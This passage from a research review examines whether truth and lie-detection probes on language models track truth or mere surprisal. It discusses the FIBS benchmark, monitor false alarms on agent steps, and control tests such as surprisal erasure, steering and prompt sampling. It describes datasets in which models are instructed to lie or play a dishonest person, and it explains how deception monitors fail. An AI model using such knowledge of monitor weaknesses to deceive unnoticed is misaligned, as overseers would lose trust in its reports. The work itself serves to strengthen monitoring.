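| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same message | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

None of the earlier probes behaves like a pure surprise detector, which would score close to zero on the likelihood test. The two probes trained on simple facts, with and without "not", scored almost perfectly. Others scored much lower, and the lowest score, 0.399, would be expected if surprise only partly influenced a probe's output.

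The compliance test was harder for almost all the probes. Surprise could also contribute here, because a round bracket is unexpected after a request for square ones. But two probes that scored 1.000 on the likelihood test scored only 0.105 and 0.141 on this one, so they cannot respond to all unexpected text in the same way. They may have detected a broken instruction, or a kind of surprise specific to formatting.

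These tests also do not identify every cause of failure. With Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on answers to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the likelihood and compliance tests and on a third test about a character's private beliefs, but its AUROC was 0.171 on answers placed after the same character's instructions.

The new probe is a logistic regression trained on simple facts, their negations, and questions that the model must answer incorrectly. For these questions, the model assigns the false answer more than 99% of the two candidate answers' combined probability. The training therefore breaks the usual links between truth and likelihood and between truth and obedience, which makes the probe's perfect scores on the likelihood and compliance tests unsurprising. The training contained no characters such as flat-earthers or medieval physicians, yet the probe's AUROC on the character tests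 was at least 0.900 in all three models.

These results are relevant to FIBS because it uses some of the same material. One of its families is the data behind the "honest and dishonest replies" probe in the table, and most of its transcripts include a follow-up question. Because FIBS is varied, it may well prevent the failures of probes trained on a single source, and a few of its families include responses that disobey an instruction to lie or to be honest. However, Hollinsworth and colleagues, who published their study the following month, cite neither critique and report no results on these tests.

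### False alarms on surprising true statements

Hollinsworth and colleagues say false alarms may be a problem for monitors in realistic use. Even a low rate adds up when a probe checks every step of an agent's work. If an honest task has 40 steps and each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about a third of such tasks will trigger at least one. The alarms are unlikely to be independent, though, and would cluster if the probe tended to flag certain kinds of honest step.

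A threshold set on one kind of text may also fail on another. In the test with exam questions, the researchers set each probe's threshold to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts. On most of the larger models, the flexible probe flagged 0 to 7% of honest answers. On two of the smallest models, it and another complex probe flagged 20 to 97%. The researchers do not say whether those answers were unusually surprising to the models.

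No monitoring study appears to have reported a separate false-alarm rate for surprising but true statements. Von Klinski and colleagues came closest by testing true answers that were less likely than false ones, but they reported AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold. A probe could rank every true-false pair correctly and still flag all the surprising truths if its threshold were set on ordinary text.

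An agent's surprising but true statements might include a report that a test passed unexpectedly or that a customer's account has a negative balance. Hollinsworth and colleagues have released FIBS and their trained probes, so other researchers could sort the honest transcripts into groups by surprisal and count the probes' false alarms in each.

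## Control tests for a truth probe

Sorting honest transcripts by surprisal would show whether a monitor tends to flag surprising truths, but not why, because the surprising statements might also be ungrammatical, concern unfamiliar things or break an instruction. Each kind of test text researchers have used separates truth from one or two such properties but not from others.

| Test text | What it separates from truth | What could still explain a probe's success |
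|---|---|---|
| Negation | How well the main words match | A rule that combines matching with the word "not" |
| Likely and unlikely text without claims | Probability, which a probe can learn here without any truth labels | False statements may be odd in other ways |
| Rewording | Familiar wording | Some rewordings are also harder to understand |
| Invented things | Familiar content | The model has no basis for calling the statements true or false |
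| Impossible events | Mere improbability | Statements about impossible events are nearly all false |
| Ungrammatical text | Correct grammar | An error can obscure the meaning |
| Context | What the reader expects next | Context also changes what is true in the text |
| The model's own answers | Who wrote the text | Instructions can make a false answer the expected one |

A convincing test must combine several of these controls. The next table lists the steps of a procedure and shows how far researchers have already used each one on truth probes.

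| Step | Use so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Cross truth with expectedness in the test statements | Used on truth probes, mainly through the word "not" |
| 2. Measure surprisal on the probed model, at the critical word and over the sentence | Used on truth probes for whole sentences; the critical word is a proposal from ERP research |
| 3. Add anomalous and ungrammatical statements as separate conditions | Proposal from ERP and grammar research |
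| 4. Train one probe with truth and probability opposed | Used on truth probes through instructions; choosing sentences by measured probability is a proposal from grammar research |
| 5. Report AUROC within bands of equal surprisal | Proposal; a related control exists for probes of answer correctness |
| 6. Compare the probe with a detector that uses only surprisal | Used on probes of answer correctness and event plausibility, and in part on falsehood monitors |
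| 7. Remove the surprisal direction and retest | Proposal; grammar researchers have removed other directions |
| 8. Read the signal before, at and after the critical word | Proposal from ERP and grammar research |
| 9. Shift the signal and check whether the model's answers change | Used on truth probes |

### Four groups of statements

Suppose a test set contains 80 expected truths, 20 surprising truths, 20 expected falsehoods and 80 surprising falsehoods. A detector that uses only expectedness labels every expected statement true and every surprising one false. It gets 160 of the 200 statements right, or 80%, but it gets every surprising truth and every expected falsehood wrong. Its average accuracy across the four groups is therefore 50%, the same as guessing.

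AUROC doesn't reveal the problem either. The 100 truths and 100 falsehoods form 10,000 pairs. In 6,400 of them, the truth is expected and the falsehood is surprising, so the detector ranks them correctly. In 3,200, the two statements are equally expected, so the detector gives them the same score and each pair counts as half correct. In the remaining 400, the truth is surprising and the falsehood is expected, so the detector ranks them wrongly. The AUROC is therefore (6,400 + 1,600)/10,000, or 0.80.

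A detector that responds to both truth and surprise can look even better. If it classifies 95% of the matched groups correctly and 35% of the mismatched ones, its overall accuracy is 83%. A detector that responds only to truth, with 80% accuracy in every group, would appear slightly worse. Reporting accuracy separately for each group avoids this mistake, but a group of 20 statements is too small for a precise estimate. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9 percentage points for a group of 20 and under 6 for a group of 50, so it would be better to divide the 200 statements into four groups of 50.

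In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) used a four-group design to separate whether an answer is correct from whether the model judges it correct, two properties that usually coincide. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered mathematics questions and questions about film actors, eight times per question. Lu kept pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same question, then asked the model whether it believed each answer.

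The informative cases were right answers that the model judged false and wrong answers that it judged true. A difference-in-means direction trained only on correctness labels followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons between the two subjects. This is a problem for fact-checking, but it is close to the desired behaviour for a monitor that should catch statements the model itself considers false. For either use, researchers need to record both the truth of each statement and the model's judgement of it. Otherwise, when a probe misclassifies a surprising truth, they cannot tell whether the probe is faulty or the model never learned the fact.

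### Filling the mismatched groups

True but surprising statements are fairly easy to write. "One of Germany's neighbours is Luxembourg" is true, but its last word may be quite surprising because Germany's eight other neighbours share the probability.

Expected falsehoods are harder to find, because a well-informed model finds most plain falsehoods improbable. The usual sources are common misconceptions, sentences with "not", and contexts that lead the model to expect a wrong answer. But the model may share the misconception, a probe can easily detect "not", and a context can change what is true in the text. Testing the probe on all three and reporting the results separately would make it less likely that one of these problems explains a good result. These statements are unusual, though, so a probe that fails on them might still work on ordinary ones.

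Using the same critical words in true and false statements also helps. "Luxembourg" is a false ending for "One of Spain's neighbours is" but a true one for "One of Belgium's neighbours is", so a probe that responds only to the word can't distinguish the true statement from the false one.

Anomalous and ungrammatical statements should be tested as separate conditions. Leivada and colleagues point out that if the dishes in a tasting experiment differ only in salt, people's facial expressions will seem to measure salt. A test with only true and false statements has the same weakness, because falsehood is the only thing that can be wrong with its sentences. Comparing "The city of Paris are in France" with "The city of Paris are in Japan" would show whether a probe still separates truth from falsehood when both sentences contain a grammatical error. For anomalous sentences such as "Dutch trains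 are sour", whose truth value is disputable, it is better to report the probe's average score than to count its output as right or wrong.

### Measuring surprisal

The measurements should come from the probed model and use exactly the text that the probe sees, including any instructions.

Many words consist of several tokens, and the usual method is to add up the tokens' surprisals, as in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026). Takmaz and colleagues instead used only the first token of each critical word, which can miss the difference between a true and a false completion. Suppose a model splits "Valletta" into "Val" and "letta", and "Valencia" into "Val" and "encia". If, after "The capital of Malta is", it gives "Val" a probability of 0.2, and then gives "letta" 0.98 and "encia" 0.001, the first-token surprisal is 1.6 for both words, but the summed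 surprisal is 1.6 for "Valletta" and 8.5 for "Valencia".

Control tests also need to measure surprisal across the whole sentence, because the words before or after the critical word can be surprising too. Takmaz and colleagues divided their final sentences into four regions and reported total and average surprisal for each region. Measuring truth-probe statements this way would show whether a statement that seems matched overall has an improbable critical word and unusually predictable words around it.

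### Training with truth and probability opposed

Li and Kim's training sets for grammar reverse the usual link between grammaticality and probability, so a probe that learned probability would rank ordinary sentences backwards. Von Klinski and colleagues came close to such a test for truth by instructing their model to answer questions incorrectly. But the wrong answer was both more probable and the one that followed the instruction, so their probe's success does not show which of these two properties had misled earlier probes.

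A dataset in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* provides another such test, although the researchers present it differently. The prompt tells Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. This makes false statements the expected ones, and the labels follow the expectation, so true statements count as lies. A probe trained on these labels could learn to classify a statement as honest because it is expected or because it is false.

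Among ordinary statements, true ones are usually expected, so a probe that had learned expectedness should have an AUROC above 0.5, and one that had learned falsehood should have an AUROC below 0.5. The AUROC was about 0.28, so the probe apparently learned factual truth with the sign reversed. This is good evidence that the model represents more than expectedness.

Probes trained on ordinary statements, however, scored close to chance on the dishonest-person data. With these labels, a pure detector of expectedness should score near 1 and a detector of factual truth near 0. The near-chance score could mean that the probes respond to both expectedness and truth, or that the instruction weakened the truth signal. The explanation remains uncertain because the researchers did not report surprisal for the statements.

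### Comparing statements with equal surprisal

Another way to control for surprisal is to sort statements into narrow bands and compare truths with falsehoods only inside each band. If band b contains n_b⁺ true and n_b⁻ false statements, the combined result is

AUROC within bands = Σ_b n_b⁺ n_b⁻ AUROC_b / Σ_b n_b⁺ n_b⁻

In the four-group example, with one band for expected statements and one for surprising ones, this uses 3,200 of the 10,000 pairs. The expectedness detector's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.5. In real data, surprisal varies within a band, so researchers should check that surprisal has an AUROC of about 0.5 there. If it does not, the bands are too wide.

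Matching both the critical word and the whole sentence leaves few statements in each band. Lu avoided this by regressing the probe's scores on average log probability and answer length, then analysing the residuals, which still tended to follow the model's judgement. Regression keeps every example but assumes a linear relation with surprisal, so it is best to report both methods.

A detector that uses only surprisal shows how much a probe adds. Studies of whether a model's answer is correct, a closely related task, have produced conflicting comparisons:

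| Study | Model or models | Probe AUROC | Output probability AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Roy and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| *A Heckler in the Hidden State* | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| *Shaking to Reveal* | Two models | 0.73 and 0.71 | 0.62 and 0.58 |

*Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) used 500 trivia questions. The probability score had an advantage because it used the whole answer, while the probes read the activations at only one of the answer's first five positions. The figures here come from the paper's table; its abstract reports larger gaps. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the methods on computer code, and *Shaking to Reveal* (2025) compared them on four sets of questions. The disagreement is a good reason to repeat this comparison for each probe and dataset.

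A probe with a lower AUROC than surprisal may still contain information that surprisal lacks. The better question is whether adding the probe's score improves predictions on new statements:

log odds of truth = β₀ + β₁·S_word + β₂·S_sentence + β₃·probe score

If the improvement disappears once the regression includes curved effects of surprisal, the probe was probably capturing those.

A probe's measured success also depends on which answers are compared. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether activations early in a model's reasoning predict a correct answer. Across different questions, the activations improved predictions little beyond what answer length, token confidence and question difficulty already provided. But they helped distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Comparing several endings of the same sentence would likewise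 prevent a truth probe from succeeding by recognising easy topics.

### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang addressed the worry that a flexible probe can learn a task by itself, whatever the activations represent. A control task replaces the real labels with random ones. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

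If a probe reaches 92% accuracy on truth labels and 60% on random labels, its selectivity is 32 percentage points. For statements about cities, researchers could give each country a random label and test the probe on new cities in the same countries. Only a probe that memorised the countries would do well.

A probe with high selectivity may still be detecting surprise. Random labels are unrelated to surprisal, so a probe that detects surprise would fail the control task but succeed on ordinary true and false statements. Control tasks therefore add to the other steps but cannot replace them.

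Training probes on random labels can also reveal the bias from choosing the best of dozens of layers, since one will often look good by chance. Researchers should either choose the layer on separate data or apply the same selection to the random-label probes.

### Removing surprisal from the activations

If a probe depends on surprisal, removing surprisal from the activations should make it worse. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues derived a way to erase a concept so that no linear classifier can recover it, while changing the activations as little as possible. For a single number such as surprisal, the method amounts to

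x′ = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / (cᵀΣ⁻¹c)

where μ is the average activation, Σ describes how the activations vary together and c is their covariance with surprisal. Afterwards, the activations have no linear correlation with surprisal.

No published study appears to have erased surprisal and then retested a truth probe. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (2023) erased truth instead, from five layers at a time, and found that performance on true-or-false questions fell most when those layers were 19 to 23 or 25 to 29.

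The main difficulty is that erasing surprisal can also erase truth. Imagine that one activation equals t (+1 for true, −1 for false) and another equals e (+1 for expected, −1 for surprising). In the four-group example, t and e have a correlation of 0.6. Erasing e sets the second activation to zero and turns the first into t − 0.6e, which gives these values:

| Group | First activation before | After |
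|---|---|---|
| Expected truths | 1 | 0.4 |
| Surprising truths | 1 | 1.6 |
| Expected falsehoods | −1 | −1.6 |
| Surprising falsehoods | −1 | −0.4 |

Erasure reduces the average gap between true and false statements from 2 to 1.28, although the first activation recorded only truth. At a correlation of 1, erasure would remove the whole gap. With equal groups, the correlation is zero and erasure doesn't change the truth signal. Researchers should therefore calculate c from balanced statements or from text that makes no claims.

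Researchers should also check whether any surprisal remains after erasure by training a new regression to predict it from the altered activations. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) shows that erasure methods can differ greatly in how much they remove. One technique lowered the AUROC of correctness probes to about 0.5 in all five models tested, but 32 rounds of another, which removes one direction at a time, left it at 0.72 to 0.75 in three of them.

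Another control tests whether erasure spares related properties. *MANCE* (2026) uses a demanding version of this test on face photographs, choosing the properties to preserve from those that correlate most with the erased one. For example, erasing whether the person is male should preserve whether the person is wearing lipstick, even though the two have a correlation of about 0.80 in absolute value. An experiment on truth probes could similarly check that a probe for grammar or topic still works after surprisal is erased.

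### When the signal appears

In "The city of Paris is in Japan and has many visitors", a probe should not detect falsehood before "Japan". If it does, it is relying on the city's name or some other early cue. Li and Kim's grammar probes passed a control of this kind. They succeeded on more datasets at the end of the sentence than at the critical word, but successful probes were more accurate at the critical word.

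A useful control compares the truth probe with a regression that predicts the critical word's surprisal, with both trained separately at each position. If both weaken at the same rate after the critical word, "Japan", they may be detecting the same signal. If the truth probe stays accurate or improves while the regression weakens, that favours a separate signal. Timing alone cannot establish whether the signals are separate, because a model might retain information about surprisal and use it later.

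Li and Kim subtracted the average activation for each token to keep the critical word's identity from affecting the result. Truth researchers could do the same, as long as each critical word appears in both true and false statements.

### Shifting the signal

The last step is to move activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change. If they don't, that is weak evidence about what the probe measures. Roy and colleagues tried six strengths in seven models and no wrong answer became right, but a signal that marks an answer as wrong need not contain the correct one. A fairer test would ask the model whether a statement is true instead of expecting it to produce a fact.

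Even then, the best direction for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, examined a range of directions given by

w ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

where Σ_W describes the variation within each class. A large λ gives the difference in means, and a small λ gives more weight to separating the classes cleanly. In all three models tested, the direction that best detected truthfulness was not the one that best changed the model's preference for true answers. Steering worked better closer to the difference in means.

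Jayabahu found a similar contrast in the game with allies and rivals. When the secret value was 1, steering one model with the more accurate truth probe moved its rate of truthful answers to rivals only between 37% and 52%. Steering with the probe trained only on ally rounds, which was less accurate in rival rounds, moved the rate between 16% and 93%.

Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at equal side effects, measured by how much each direction changed the model's predictions on unrelated text. Researchers could use the same method to compare a truth direction, a surprisal direction and random directions. The statements should come from all four groups. The model should answer with arbitrary letters whose meanings are sometimes swapped, because otherwise a direction that only makes the word "TRUE" more likely would seem to change the model's judgement.

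### Results that each hypothesis predicts

| Test | The probe reads only surprise | The probe reads only truth | The probe reads both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched groups | Almost all wrong | About as accurate as on the other groups | Less accurate than on the other groups, possibly below 50% |
| Opposed training, ordinary test statements | AUROC below 0.5 | Almost unchanged | Lower, possibly below 0.5 |
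| Bands of equal surprisal | AUROC about 0.5 | About as high as for all pairs | Above 0.5 but lower than for all pairs |
| Adding the probe to a surprisal-only detector | No improvement | Improvement | Improvement |
| Ungrammatical truths | Lower scores as surprisal rises | Scores stay high | Lower scores, but above those of equally surprising falsehoods |
| Same probe after erasing surprisal | AUROC about 0.5 | Almost unchanged | Better on mismatched groups, worse on the others |
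| Shifting the signal in negated statements | Answers follow how expected the words are | If answers change, they follow truth | Answers follow a mixture of the two |

These predictions assume that the model can judge whether the statements are true and that erasure used a balanced set. The prediction in the last row is the least certain, because a probe can detect a property that the model does not use for its answers.

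The extra conditions are necessary because the second column could also describe a probe that detects something else correlated with truth, such as obedience to an instruction. If an existing probe fails on the mismatched groups, training a new one on balanced statements and testing it on new topics can show whether the model still contains a usable signal.

### Sampling statements and prompts

A thousand statements about different cities, all built from one template, cover many cities but only one template. Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Clark criticised researchers for drawing general conclusions about language from the particular words they had happened to choose. Researchers testing truth probes should put all versions of a fact in either the training set or the test set, and calculate uncertainty by resampling facts and templates instead of individual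 sentences.

Control tests should also sample the prompts used to build a probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) showed how much a probe can depend on their wording. The probes were meant to detect a model's internal signal that it is being tested. Noël wrote six prompts that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, using identical tasks.

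Two directions built from the same pair of prompts, but with different tasks, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs averaged only 0.37 (an angle of about 68 degrees). Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and the probe's score ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wording, so larger models could seem either more or less aware of tests.

More tasks would not have helped much. Noël calculated the reliability of comparisons between models on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.018 for a single pair of prompts. With unlimited tasks it would approach 0.021, compared with 0.541 with unlimited prompts. These estimates come from four models in one family, and the exact values differed in two other families.

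Noël did not test truth probes, but researchers often build those by the same difference-in-means method. In related work on deception, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes to the system prompt. In Jayabahu's game, training a new probe for each of 14 prompts gave AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while one fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. But when the model had to work out the secret value, fixed probes from the simpler game fell as low as 0.282, although new ones reached 1.000.

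A simple calculation shows why a few extra prompts can be worth more than many extra statements. If results vary with a standard deviation of σ_p between prompts and σ_i between statements, the standard error of the average over k prompts and n statements is roughly

√(σ_p²/k + σ_i²/n)

If the standard deviation is 0.10 across prompts (σ_p) and 0.40 across statements (σ_i), the standard error with one prompt and 400 statements is 0.102. Using 1,600 statements lowers it only to 0.100, but using nine prompts with the original 400 statements lowers it to 0.039.

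Poulis and colleagues varied the question that came before their statements. The control tests should do the same and measure surprisal again under each prompt.
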